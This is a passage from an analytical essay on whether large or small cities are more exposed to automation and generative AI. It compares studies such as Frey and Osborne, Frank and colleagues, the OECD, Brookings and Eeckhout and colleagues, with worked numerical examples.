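Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines usually take over particular tasks, not whole occupations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveys adults about the tasks they do at work. Arntz and colleagues used this survey to estimate the risk for individual jobs in 21 countries, so two people with the same job title could have different scores. They found that only 9% of American jobs were automatable, against Frey and Osborne's 47%. Even in occupations that Frey and Osborne had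 rated high-risk, workers did some tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

The estimate depends on how researchers use the survey. *Automation, skills use and training*, a later OECD working paper, uses the same survey with a more detailed list of occupations and a choice of abilities closer to Frey and Osborne's. According to a summary from the Center for Jobs, 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, and another 32% had a 50% to 70% chance.

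When Frank and colleagues replaced Frey and Osborne's scores with those of Arntz and colleagues, exposure still fell with city size, but only by 1.24 points for each tenfold increase. The correlation weakened to −0.26, so size explained about 7% of the variation.

We would expect a smaller slope if the task-based scores lie closer together. If every occupation's score moved 60% of the way towards the same value, the gap between any two cities would shrink by 60%, but the correlation with city size would not change because every city would keep its place in the ranking. The correlation halved, so the new scores must also rank the cities differently. Part of the original trend therefore depends on which occupations Frey and Osborne considered safe.

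This comparison also loses the main advantage of the task-based approach. To apply the scores to American cities, Frank and colleagues had to convert them back into one score per occupation, which hides any differences between cities within the same occupation.

### Which jobs account for the gap

Frank and colleagues then asked how much each occupation contributes to the gap between small and large cities. The gap is:

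gap = sum of score × (share in small city − share in large city)

The individual terms of this sum are misleading. Software developers have a low score and are rarer in small cities, which should make small cities more exposed. But their term is negative, because a positive score multiplies a negative difference in shares. Frank and colleagues solve this by subtracting the large city's exposure from every score:

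gap = sum of (score − exposure of large city) × (share in small city − share in large city)

The total stays the same because the shares in each city add up to 1, so the differences in shares add up to 0, and multiplying them all by a constant still gives 0. Each term now compares the occupation with the average job in the large city.

Suppose there are only three occupations. Cashiers have a score of 0.9, and software developers and teachers each have a score of 0.1. Exposure is 0.50 in the small city and 0.42 in the large one, a gap of 0.08.

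| Occupation | Score | Share in small city | Share in large city | Score − 0.42 | Contribution | Percentage of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 0.9 | 50% | 40% | 0.48 | +0.048 | 60% |
| Software developers | 0.1 | 10% | 30% | −0.32 | +0.064 | 80% |
| Teachers | 0.1 | 40% | 30% | −0.32 | −0.032 | −40% |

Cashiers widen the gap because they are exposed and more common in the small city. Developers widen it because they are less exposed and more common in the large city. Teachers narrow it because they are less exposed but more common in the small city.

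The percentages depend on which city serves as the benchmark. If we subtract the small city's exposure of 0.50 instead, the contributions become 50%, 100% and −50%. An occupation with a score between the two benchmarks would even change sign, so the sign is reliable only for occupations with clearly high or clearly low scores. (The preprint's supplement swaps the words "resilient" and "susceptible" in its list of the possible cases, but its formula is correct.)

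In the real data, the three occupations behave as they do in the example. Cashiers contribute the most to the gap between the 50 smallest and the 50 largest cities, and software developers also widen it, while elementary school teachers narrow it. Cashiers and elementary school teachers have almost the same scaling exponent, so their shares fall with city size at nearly the same rate. They affect the gap in opposite ways only because Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a high score and teachers a low one.

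Overall, occupations with low scores account for more of the gap than those with high scores. Technical jobs explain much of it, and a group of more automatable jobs explains a similar amount. The gap therefore arises because small cities have both more routine jobs and fewer technical jobs.

### Does specialisation explain exposure?

Frank and colleagues also tried to predict each city's exposure with linear regressions. They started with five general characteristics: total employment, median household income, output per person, the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, and the number of different occupations. They then added measures of specialisation based on the normalised entropy of jobs and skills.

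| What the model includes | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| City size only | 0.28 |
| Normalised entropy of skills only | 0.20 |
| Five general characteristics | 0.53 |
| Five characteristics and normalised entropy of skills | 0.60 |
| Five characteristics and all three specialisation measures | 0.66 |

Of the three specialisation measures, the entropy of skills is the best predictor on its own, but city size alone does better. To check that the full model was not just fitting noise, it was estimated on a random half of the cities and used to predict the other half, 1,000 times. On average, it still explained about ten percentage points more of the variation than the model with only the general characteristics. The full model fits some cities poorly. Warner Robins, Georgia, and Boulder are much less exposed than it predicts, while Napa and Carson City are much more exposed.

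The coefficient on city size is positive in some of the models and negative in others. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the close correlation between size and specialisation, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects reliably. These results therefore don't show how much city size matters by itself or whether specialisation protects a city, and Frank and colleagues warn against reading them as proof of cause.

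Part of the link between skills and exposure also comes from how the two were measured. Frey and Osborne calculated their scores from nine O*NET ratings, and Frank and colleagues calculated the entropy of skills from 230 ratings in the same database. Both then averaged over the same job mix. An occupation with a distinctive pattern of skills, such as a high rating for originality, therefore affects both sides of the regression. Frey and Osborne used level ratings and Frank and colleagues used importance ratings, which reduces this overlap but does not remove it, because originality is usually also rated as important in occupations that need a lot of it.

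Exposure has a correlation of −0.86 with a city's share of mental tasks and 0.69 with its share of mainly physical ones. The same caution applies here, because these figures partly reflect the assumption that creative work is safe. The link between exposure and city size does not have this problem, because the employment figures come from a separate survey.

### How wrong could the scores be?

Frank and colleagues tested whether errors in the scores could have produced the trend. They added a random error to every occupation's score, recalculated each city's exposure, and repeated this 500 times for each size of error. The correlation with city size stayed close to −0.53 until the errors reached about 0.15 in either direction, and it was still clearly negative with errors of up to 0.5. They also removed occupations at random, and the trend reversed in some trials only when they removed half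 of the occupations.

These tests cover only errors that are unrelated to each other, which largely cancel out across a city's hundreds of occupations. Errors would not cancel out in this way if Frey and Osborne misjudged a whole type of work. Suppose creative and technical jobs make up 30% of employment in small cities and 45% in large ones. If the scores for these jobs were all too low by 0.33, correcting them would add 0.10 to the exposure of small cities and 0.15 to that of large ones. This would close the gap of 0.05 between them, even though the errors are smaller than the largest ones in the random test.

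The scores also leave out wages. Frey and Osborne point out that firms may not adopt labour-saving machines where wages are low. Wages are generally lower in small cities, so employers there may have less reason to automate a job that a machine could do. If so, actual automation would differ less between small and large cities than exposure does.

### Does dividing labour make it easier to automate?

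The finer division of labour in large cities could still make jobs there easier to automate. Frey and Osborne explain that machines handle variation badly, so firms can often automate a job by first making it more uniform. The assembly line, for example, turned a craftsman's varied work into repetitive steps. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where weather and uneven ground don't affect the robots. In warehouses, Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could track their location.

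Frank and colleagues accept this argument but say its effect depends on what a city specialises in, as the contrast between Detroit and San Francisco suggests. They argue that the division of labour lets workers in large cities specialise in analytical and managerial skills, which machines are less able to replace. They also find that the average number of workers per firm rises with the logarithm of city size, and suggest that larger firms can support both specialists and the managers who coordinate them.

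We can learn little about an occupation's Frey and Osborne automation score from how specialised it is. Telemarketers rank just behind statisticians among the occupations with the most specialised skills, but Frey and Osborne put telemarketers in the high-risk category. Their safe jobs include both generalist jobs that need social intelligence, such as chief executive, and specialist jobs that involve new ideas, such as mathematician.

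The two cities are weaker evidence. Detroit's carmakers also lost their dominance of the American market, so automation was not the only cause of the city's decline. The reply also depends on the assumption behind the scores, that analytical skills are hard to automate.

The argument is that a job is easier to automate in a large city than in a small one. Frank and colleagues' data can't settle this, because their method gives the job the same score in both. Atalay and colleagues found that jobs in the same occupation involve less routine manual work in larger places, which is evidence against the argument, at least for the kind of work that robots do.

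### Different scores, opposite results

Feng and Rutherford (2023), in *The dynamic resilience of urban labour networks*, compared several sets of scores and found that the direction of the trend depends on which set they used. They were studying which occupations would spread a new technology through a city's workforce. For example, if self-driving technology reaches truck drivers, it might next reach tractor operators, whose skills are similar.

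They linked 774 occupations by the similarity of their skills. For each pair, they took the lower of the two ratings for each skill, added these up, and divided the total by the sum of the higher ratings. If one occupation has ratings of 4 and 2 for two skills and another has 2 and 2, the similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. They then gave each occupation in each city an influence score, which is higher if it has more workers and if its skills resemble those of many other occupations. They averaged the automation scores of a city's occupations, weighted by influence.

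Influence is different from the average exposure of a city's workers. It depends on the logarithm of the number of workers in an occupation, so an occupation with 10,000 workers counts only twice as much as an equally similar one with 100. Feng and Rutherford checked their measure by simulating how a technology spreads, and it spread faster when it started in influential occupations. But the simulation is not an independent test, because it also assumes that technology moves between occupations with similar skills.

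An analysis using Frey and Osborne's scores found the same trend as Frank and colleagues. It also found that highly exposed occupations were less influential in larger cities. The correlation between an occupation's score and its influence was about 0.2 in the smallest cities and −0.2 in the largest, and it fell with population (r = −0.43). College towns such as Ithaca and Ann Arbor were exceptions, with low exposure despite their small size.

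They then switched to scores by Michael Webb, who compared descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of patents. With his scores for AI patents, the trend reversed and larger cities were more exposed (r = 0.40). The appendix to Feng and Rutherford's 2022 preprint adds other sets of scores.

| Scores | Basis | Exposure in larger cities |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | expert labels and nine O*NET ratings | lower |
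| Suitability for machine learning | 23 statements applied to 2,069 work activities | lower |
| Webb, AI | overlap between tasks and AI patents | higher |
| Webb, software and robots | overlap between tasks and software or robot patents | unclear |

The last row is unclear because the paper's main text reports no relationship between city size and exposure to robots or software, while its appendix reports that exposure to both rises with city size. Either result is surprising for robots, since routine manual work is more common in small cities. The robot result may come from the unusual weighting, which gives little extra weight to the most common jobs.

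The study is therefore weak evidence of how many workers are exposed in each city. But the reversal between Frey and Osborne's scores and Webb's AI scores must come from the scores themselves, because both calculations use the same cities, workers and weighting method. Frank and colleagues could not have found this reversal using random errors, because the two sets of scores disagree systematically about which kinds of work machines can do.

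### China

Frank and several of his co-authors also worked on a similar study of China, *Automation impacts on China's polarized job market* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021). The study matched 413 Chinese occupations to American ones and gave each Chinese occupation the average Frey and Osborne score of its matches. Three students did the first round of matching, and the researchers resolved the cases where the students disagreed completely. The detailed job figures came from the 2010 census and covered 102 cities.

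The average exposure was 79%, much higher than in the United States. Chen and colleagues call this the share of jobs at high risk, but they used Frank and colleagues' formula, which gives an average score. It is therefore not comparable with the estimate that 47% of American jobs are at high risk. Exposure was 64% in Beijing and 67% in Shanghai, but 83% in Nanyang, another large city.

Across all 102 cities, there was no significant relationship between exposure and total employment (p = 0.86). But exposure fell with city size, more steeply than in the United States, among the 20 cities with more state-funded elite universities and more frequent high-speed trains, both taken as signs of central government support. Among the other 82 cities, exposure rose with size. Grouping the cities by administrative rank gave the same pattern.

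Chen and colleagues suggest that the government helped some cities become centres of research, finance and services, and left others to specialise in farming, mining or manufacturing. They had no historical planning documents to test this, so their explanation is a guess. Cities with good prospects may also have attracted universities and railways.

The study's "cities" are prefectures, large administrative areas that can include a lot of countryside. In Nanyang, 79% of workers are in farming and related industries, according to Chen and colleagues' 2019 preprint. The larger "cities" in the second group may therefore be more exposed partly because they contain more farmers, whose jobs have high scores. The study is better evidence about regions than about metropolitan areas.

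Even so, it supports the view that what a place specialises in matters. In China, places whose workers are spread more evenly over occupations are less exposed. Chen and colleagues say this matches the American results, but Frank and colleagues used the same measure and found the opposite, that American cities with a less even job mix tend to be less exposed. Both results make sense if specialised places in the United States often have many analytical jobs, while specialised places in China often depend on farms, mines or factories.

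### How the forecasts have fared

Frey and Osborne expected the jobs in their high-risk category to become automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", which means by about 2023 to 2033. Far fewer than 47% of American jobs have disappeared, but Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how many would. Arntz and colleagues also warned against treating such scores as forecasts of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs.

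*Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (2019) reports that exposure to industrial robots considerably reduced employment and wages in Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016. This fits Frey and Osborne's expectation that factory work would be among the first to be automated.

Their forecast of the order in which jobs would become automatable has done worse. They expected automation to reach transport, production and office support first, then slow down until engineers had solved the much harder problems of automating creative and social work. They thought it unlikely that machines would automate highly creative work, such as developing new mathematical principles, in the next few decades. AI systems now write software, draft legal documents and prove new theorems, while people still drive most trucks.

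Frey and Osborne gave low automation scores to many technical and professional jobs because they require originality, and these jobs are more common in large cities. The scores are still a reasonable guide to exposure to machines that do routine physical or clerical work, but they systematically understate how much of the work in large cities newer AI systems can do.

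## Are large cities more exposed to generative AI?

In most estimates, large cities are more exposed to generative AI than small ones, whereas earlier research found them less exposed to robots and routine software. This reversal can occur without anyone changing jobs, because large and small cities have different mixes of jobs and each technology affects those jobs to different degrees.

| | Analytic office jobs | Routine jobs | Care jobs | Large city's exposure | Small city's exposure |
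|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in the large city | 40% | 35% | 25% | | |
| Share of workers in the small city | 20% | 55% | 25% | | |
| Scores for robots and routine software | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Scores for generative AI | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Care jobs have the same share in both cities, so they do not affect the gap in exposure. The large city's share of analytic jobs is 20 percentage points higher, and its share of routine jobs is 20 points lower. Its exposure minus the small city's is therefore 0.2 × (analytic score − routine score), which is −0.14 for robots and +0.08 for generative AI. The large city is more exposed only when the technology can do more of the work in analytic jobs than in routine ones.

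### How the 2023 scores were made

Most estimates for cities start from the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, gave to American occupations. They took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O*NET. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave each of them one of three ratings, depending on what it would take to halve the time a person needs:

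- E1 if a language model with a simple chat window would be enough
- E2 if it would take extra software built on top of the model
- E0 if neither would save that much time

Scavette, Jenkins and Ding (2025), in *Occupational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Third Federal Reserve District*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia report, explain how to calculate an occupation's exposure scores from these ratings. Alpha is the share of tasks rated E1. Beta adds half the share rated E2, and gamma adds all of it. An occupation with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and four E0 tasks would have an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a gamma of 0.6.

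Measured exposure depends heavily on which of these scores is used. By the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone. With the extra software, up to 49% had at least half exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that better-paid occupations tend to have higher scores. Their scores correlate negatively with earlier scores for exposure to robots and for routine manual work, and the example depends on this pattern. Scavette and colleagues' median beta scores for groups of occupations show that routine office work is different.

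| Occupational group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.597 |
| Business and financial | 0.504 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.500 |
| Education and library | 0.416 |
| Transport | 0.143 |
| Factory production | 0.065 |
| Construction and mining | 0.026 |

Large cities are more exposed mainly because they have more technical workers and fewer people who make, build or move things. Routine office tasks vary little with city size, so they add about as much to exposure in small cities as in large ones. If the share of a city's workers in computing were ten percentage points higher and the share in factories ten points lower, its exposure would be about five points higher. Replacing office clerks with financial analysts would barely change it. These estimates are rough because the medians count every occupation once, however many people work in it.

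### Comparing metropolitan areas with everywhere else

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, combined the 2023 scores with local job mixes in *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* (2025). It reports that 35% of workers in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere could see half or more of their tasks affected. The share is 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas.

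The Brookings figures may show the average share of tasks exposed, although they are described as the share of workers above a threshold of one half. According to its note on method, Brookings multiplied each occupation's average score by the number of local workers and added up the results, which would give an average. The narrow range of the results also fits an average better. Even within California, county figures run only from 26.7% to 42.8%.

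The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) adapts the same scores for regions in 36 countries. It counts workers as exposed if AI could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their tasks. With the language models of the time and no extra software, 32% of workers in urban areas were exposed, compared with 21% elsewhere. In the European Union, the figures were 36% in cities and 21% in rural areas.

Results that use different thresholds can't be compared directly. Suppose workers in two cities have 15%, 30% or 60% of their tasks exposed. The shares of workers in these three groups are 30%, 40% and 30% in City A, and 40%, 40% and 20% in City B.

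| Measure | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with at least 20% of tasks exposed | 70% | 60% |
| Workers with at least 50% of tasks exposed | 30% | 20% |
| Average share of tasks exposed | 34.5% | 30% |

City A's exposure could be reported as 70%, 30% or 34.5%, and its lead over City B as ten points or less than five. The OECD's 32% and Brookings' 35% are close only by coincidence. The OECD's own figures vary widely with the definition. Across its member countries, 26% of workers were exposed to the models alone and 1% were highly exposed. The OECD expects these shares to rise to 70% and 39% once software makers have built the extra tools.

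The finding that large cities are more exposed to generative AI is more reliable than the estimates of how exposed they are. The OECD also estimated regions' risk from technologies that existed by the end of 2021, before the public had access to ChatGPT. Regions with a low risk from these technologies tend to be highly exposed to generative AI. In Greater London, under 1% of jobs were at high risk from the older technologies, but 77% of workers could become highly exposed to generative AI. Some regions, such as Andalusia and Sicily, have low figures for both.

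However, these comparisons are only weak evidence about how large and small cities differ. The American figures group all metropolitan areas together, whether they have 60,000 people or 19 million, and compare them with places outside them. Even if large cities were no more exposed than small ones, the five-point gap could still appear because rural areas had more farm and factory jobs than either.

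### An earlier estimate from AI patents

*What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), another Brookings report, did compare cities by size, three years before ChatGPT. It used Michael Webb's patent-based scores. Webb collected 16,400 AI patents and extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. An occupation has a high score if its tasks in O*NET contain many of the same pairs.

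Muro and colleagues divided places into non-metropolitan areas, small cities with fewer than 250,000 people, medium-sized cities, and large cities with more than a million. Smaller and more rural places were clearly less exposed than large cities, but the differences were modest. From the 10th to the 90th percentile, places of every size had average exposure scores between about −0.25 and 0.10 standard deviations from the national average, while occupations ranged from −1.37 for restaurant cooks to 3.03 for market research analysts.

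Webb's scores are weaker support for the later estimates than they first appear, because the two sets of scores often differ on which jobs are exposed. Webb's are high for farm work (1.48) and factory production (0.84), which have some of the lowest scores for generative AI, and below average for office support and even for web developers. As a result, the farming and logistics centre of Bakersfield ranks second in exposure among the 100 largest American cities, behind San Jose, and Detroit ranks sixth. Small factory towns such as Elkhart, Indiana, also rank high.

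*Follow the money* (2024) scores occupations by what AI start-ups are developing. It also ranks San Jose and Seattle near the top, but it puts Midwestern cities at the bottom. The patents described AI that recognises images, detects faults and controls machines, much of which is useful in a factory. Technology hubs are highly exposed on almost any AI score, but the ranking of manufacturing cities depends on which kind of AI the score covers.

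### The newest rankings

Scavette and colleagues counted an occupation as exposed if its beta score was in the top quarter of all occupations. In the Philadelphia Fed's district, which covers Delaware and parts of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, Trenton had the highest share of jobs in these occupations, at 34%. The share was 25% in both Philadelphia and the university town of State College, and 15% in Vineland. Trenton and State College are both far smaller than Philadelphia, so size does not determine the order. But all the major cities from Washington to Boston were in the most exposed fifth of American cities.

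*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in 2026 by Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, estimates job losses as well as exposure. It projects that about 6% of American jobs will disappear within two to five years. The projected losses, as a share of local jobs, are largest in places such as San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco. The 25 cities at highest risk also include the small university cities of Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor.

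These projections depend heavily on assumptions. Digital Planet combined the 2023 scores with two older sets of scores, and used records of how people use the AI assistants Claude and Microsoft Copilot to estimate how far each task is already automated. It assumed that the most automated tasks are 25% automated, and that every task will move along the same S-shaped curve. The assumed progress would take a task from 10% automated to 94%. Digital Planet also left out new jobs that AI might create. The projected loss ranges from 2.7 million jobs with slower adoption to 19.5 million with faster adoption. The ranking of the cities is probably more informative than the percentages.

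A single employer can dominate the job mix in a small city. A university with 15,000 staff would account for 15% of jobs in a city with 100,000 workers, but less than 0.2% in New York, which has about nine million. We should therefore expect small cities at both ends of any ranking. Digital Planet suggests that a university town's small workforce amplifies its percentage loss, but a small workforce doesn't do this by itself.

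In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 American metropolitan areas on their exposure to generative AI. It had already rated almost 2,900 skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them. For each sector, such as software development or caregiving, it calculated the share of skills that AI could transform. Each city's score is the average of these shares, weighted by how many of the jobs advertised there in the year to May 2026 were in each sector.

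San Jose had the highest exposure score, 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The lowest scores, about 40, were in Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. The average was 44, so most cities must be only a few points apart. Two smaller places were also in the top ten: Lexington Park in Maryland, which has a naval air station, and Huntsville in Alabama, a centre of aerospace research. Huntsville's score was about the same as New York's, at 49.

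Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) replaces the 2023 ratings with scores based on how people use Anthropic's AI models. Urban counties are still the most exposed. The study is mainly about where exposed workers live and how they vote.

### Is it city size that matters?

Most of these studies list places or compare broad categories, and only one of them groups cities by size.

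| Source | What it measures | Does it compare cities by size? |
|---|---|---|
| Muro and colleagues, 2019 | Average patent-based AI score | Yes, in three size classes |
| OECD, 2024 | Share of workers above a threshold | No, urban and non-urban areas |
| Brookings, 2025 | Exposure from the 2023 scores | No, metropolitan and other areas |
| Scavette and colleagues, 2025 | Share of jobs in the most exposed quarter of occupations | No, lists cities |
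| Digital Planet, 2026 | Projected job losses | No, lists cities |
| Brookings, 2026 | Exposure from recorded AI use | No, compares counties |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026 | Share of skills AI could transform | No, lists cities |

The lists still contain some evidence about size. About one American city in seven has more than a million people, so if size made no difference, one or two of Indeed's ten most exposed cities should be that large. Eight are, and all five of the least exposed cities are small. Large cities are therefore very likely to be more exposed on average, which agrees with the 2019 result and with the positive correlation that Feng and Rutherford found using Webb's AI scores.

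City size probably has only a modest effect on exposure to generative AI. Digital Planet projects that New York, the country's largest city, would lose more than 600,000 of its roughly nine million jobs. This is about 7%, compared with 6% nationally. New York is also only five points above the average in Indeed's ranking.

Population alone is a poor predictor of a city's exposure to generative AI. San Jose and Las Vegas each have roughly two million people, but Brookings puts their exposure 12 points apart, more than twice the gap between metropolitan areas and the rest of the country. Of the 25 largest cities, Digital Planet lists San Antonio, Riverside, St. Louis and Orlando among the least affected.

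For the earlier technologies, Frank and colleagues measured how exposure changes with each tenfold increase in a city's employment, and how much of the variation in exposure city size explains. The published rankings of generative AI exposure aren't enough to calculate either figure, which would require the scores for every city. The generative AI studies may also slightly understate the gap between large and small cities, because they use national scores for each occupation, and jobs with the same title involve somewhat more analysis and writing in large cities.

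### Education and industry

According to the OECD, regions differ in exposure to generative AI mainly because of their industries. Across the European Union, 71% of workers in information and communication were exposed to the models of the time, compared with 5% in agriculture. Highly educated workers were also more than twice as exposed as less educated ones. A 2024 study by Abrahams and Levy, cited by Scavette and colleagues, found the highest exposure in well-educated American cities with many professional services jobs, such as Denver and Washington.

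Each occupation has the same exposure score in every city, so education and industry help explain a city's exposure only because they reflect which occupations it has.

A rough calculation suggests that education could account for most of the five-point gap in exposure between metropolitan areas and the rest. In the Philadelphia Fed's figures, the median score is 0.449 for occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree and 0.140 for the others. At those scores, raising the share of degree-level jobs by ten points would add about three points to a city's exposure. If Brookings' percentages are averages, a difference of about 16 points in that share would be enough to explain the gap.

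But education is an imperfect guide to exposure. Optometrists and physician assistants need degrees but score only 0.05 and 0.125, while customer service representatives and legal secretaries don't need degrees and score 0.705 and 0.761. A small city with a large call centre could be more exposed than a city of the same size with a large hospital and many more graduates. In Philadelphia, the three most common highly exposed occupations are office clerks, customer service representatives and secretaries.

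None of these studies compares large and small cities with similar education levels and industries, so we can't tell whether size matters beyond those two factors. I expect most of the effect of size would disappear in such a comparison, since large cities are more exposed mainly because they have a larger share of technical and professional jobs.

### Small cities and the ability to adapt

High exposure is a bigger problem for workers who would struggle to find another job. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 37.1 million Americans work in highly exposed jobs. About 70% of them are in occupations whose workers would, on average, be well placed to change jobs.

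Exposed workers who would struggle to move to other jobs are not spread evenly across the country. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) says the researchers were most concerned about college towns, state capitals and small metropolitan areas, which have many administrative and clerical workers. Large cities could therefore have more exposed workers, while exposed workers in small cities have more to lose. Rankings by average exposure hide this difference because they treat a clerk and a financial analyst with the same score as equally at risk.

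### From chatbots to agents

The 2023 raters had in mind the language models of that time, which mostly answered questions in a chat window. By 2026, many AI systems work as agents, which means that they carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way. This could change the gap between cities in several ways, as the example at the start of this section shows:

- If every score rose by 0.3, exposure would be 0.66 in the large city and 0.58 in the small one. Both would be far more exposed, but the gap would still be 0.08.
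- If only the score for analytic jobs rose, from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap would widen to 0.14.
- If AI also made robots much better and the score for routine jobs rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the gap would disappear.

The second case seems closest to what has happened so far. Agents provide much of the extra software that the E2 rating assumed, so gamma is now a better guide than alpha. The OECD estimates that the share of highly exposed workers in information and communication rises from 5% with the models alone to almost 90% with the extra software. In finance and insurance it reaches almost 97%. Even with the extra software, it would be only 7% in agriculture and less than a quarter in construction. In the European Union, the resulting gap between cities and rural areas ranges from about 8 percentage points in Belgium to 35 in Romania.

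Models have also improved at work that counted as difficult in the 2023 scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying on science and critical thinking tended to have lower scores. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, designed by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. New ratings would probably raise the scores of scientists and engineers, who are more common in large cities.

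New ratings on the old scale would still miss part of the change. A task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, and it gets the same score if an AI agent does all of it. Two cities could therefore have the same score even if AI only speeds up the work in one and does all of it in the other.

The evidence from newer scores is limited but mostly consistent with the earlier findings. The 2026 Brookings study also found the urban pattern, using records of actual use. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which scores occupations by a different method, also finds that exposure generally rises with pay. Neither study rated tasks by what AI agents can do in 2026. Lund and colleagues warn that the limitations of the 2023 scores have grown as researchers apply them to later years and other places.

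The jobs are changing too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measures the exposure of the work described in each job advertisement instead of giving each occupation a fixed score. Average exposure has fallen, mainly in the occupations that were most exposed at the start. If this continues, the gap in exposure between large and small cities could narrow even as AI improves. Large cities would not necessarily be safer, since employers may have stopped advertising some tasks because AI now does them.

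## What has happened to workers in exposed jobs in large and small cities?

Between about 1990 and 2015, routine office jobs in the United States and middle-paid jobs in France declined faster in large cities than in small ones, although forecasts from the 2010s rated large cities as less exposed to automation. Researchers have measured where people use generative AI and how pay and employment have changed in the occupations exposed to it, but the main American studies do not compare large cities with small ones.

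### Office software in expensive cities

A company in New York pays about as much for accounting software as one in a small town, but it must pay its bookkeepers more because housing is expensive. Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro (2021), in *IT and Urban Polarization*, argue that firms in expensive cities therefore have a stronger reason to replace routine office workers with information technology (IT).

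One study combined American census data with records of IT spending at more than 200,000 workplaces in 2015. Firms spent more on IT per worker in cities with higher rents, even after controls for differences between firms. Routine office jobs, such as bookkeeper, administrative assistant and data entry clerk, also declined fastest in large and expensive cities. In 1990, these jobs made up a larger share of employment where rents were higher, but by 2015 they made up a smaller share there, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026).

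Eeckhout and colleagues built a model to estimate how much of this change came from cheaper IT. In the model, workers choose a city and an occupation, and firms choose how much labour and IT to use. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which IT per worker rises when IT becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. They estimated this elasticity at 2.5 for routine office work and 0.87 for non-routine work such as science and engineering.

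Suppose wages are 50% higher in an expensive city than in a cheap one, and IT costs the same in both. Other things being equal, firms in the expensive city would use about 2.8 times as much IT per routine office worker (1.5^2.5), but only 1.4 times as much per engineer (1.5^0.87). Compared with firms in the cheap city, they would spend about 1.8 times as much on IT per dollar of wages in routine office work, but slightly less in engineering. Firms in expensive cities therefore shift spending from clerks to software but keep their engineers.

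The price of IT fell by about 65% between 1990 and 2015. Researchers compared what happened with a simulated labour market in which the price had stayed at its 1990 level. They concluded that cheaper IT explains about 30% of the difference in the decline of routine office jobs between expensive and cheap cities. Most of the difference therefore has other causes, which could include trade.

The 30% comes from the model, because the spending records cover only one year and do not show firms buying software and then cutting staff. Total IT spending also includes equipment that does not replace workers. Eeckhout and colleagues therefore checked a narrower measure, the share of workplaces with software that links accounting, personnel and sales records and so reduces the need for clerks. The results were similar but weaker, and the data covered only about 16% of workers in the average city.

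In this argument, city size matters only because large cities tend to have a higher cost of living. Employers in a large city with cheap housing would have less reason to replace their clerks than employers in a smaller, more expensive city.

Frank and colleagues based their forecasts on job mixes from 2014, after expensive cities had already lost many routine office jobs. Part of the low exposure they found in large cities may therefore be a result of earlier automation.

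### Middle-paid jobs in French cities

In many rich countries, middle-paid jobs have declined while low-paid and high-paid jobs have grown, which economists call labour market polarisation. *Labor Market Polarization and The Great Urban Divergence* (Davis, Mengus and Michalski, 2020) tracks polarisation across French cities from 1994 to 2015, using the reports that companies must file on every job, including its hours, pay and location. It finds polarisation in nearly every city.

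Large cities started with relatively few middle-paid jobs but lost the most. This contradicts a common assumption that places with more of the threatened jobs will lose more of them. Davis and colleagues found that the assumption held for the middle-paid jobs that seemed easiest to automate or move abroad, but not for middle-paid jobs as a whole.

Large cities lost mainly the better-paid of their middle-wage jobs, and gained many high-paid jobs and some low-paid ones. Small cities changed less overall. They lost mainly the worse-paid of their middle-wage jobs, and their low-paid jobs grew more strongly.

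In the researchers' model, automation or offshoring lowers wages for middle-paid work everywhere, so some workers move into high-paid jobs and others into low-paid ones. The size of this shift depends partly on how productive a city is in other kinds of work, so a city with fewer middle-paid jobs can lose more of them.

Any forecast that multiplies a city's job mix by national scores assumes that a technology affects an occupation equally everywhere. This is a problem because, in France, the same pressure seems to have had a larger effect on middle-paid work in large cities than in small ones.

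The French results do not isolate the effect of automation, since offshoring would produce the same pattern and the researchers had no direct data on technology. They also cover only private companies, excluding farming and craftspeople. A small city that depends on a hospital and a town hall for jobs might look different if public employers were included.

### Were large cities sheltered?

American workers without degrees had a similar experience to the French middle class, according to the economist David Autor's 2019 lecture *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*. They were once more likely to hold skilled clerical and factory jobs in dense cities than elsewhere, and they earned much more there. Most of those jobs have gone, along with much of the extra pay. Many of these workers now do low-paid service work, even though large cities have become more skilled on average.

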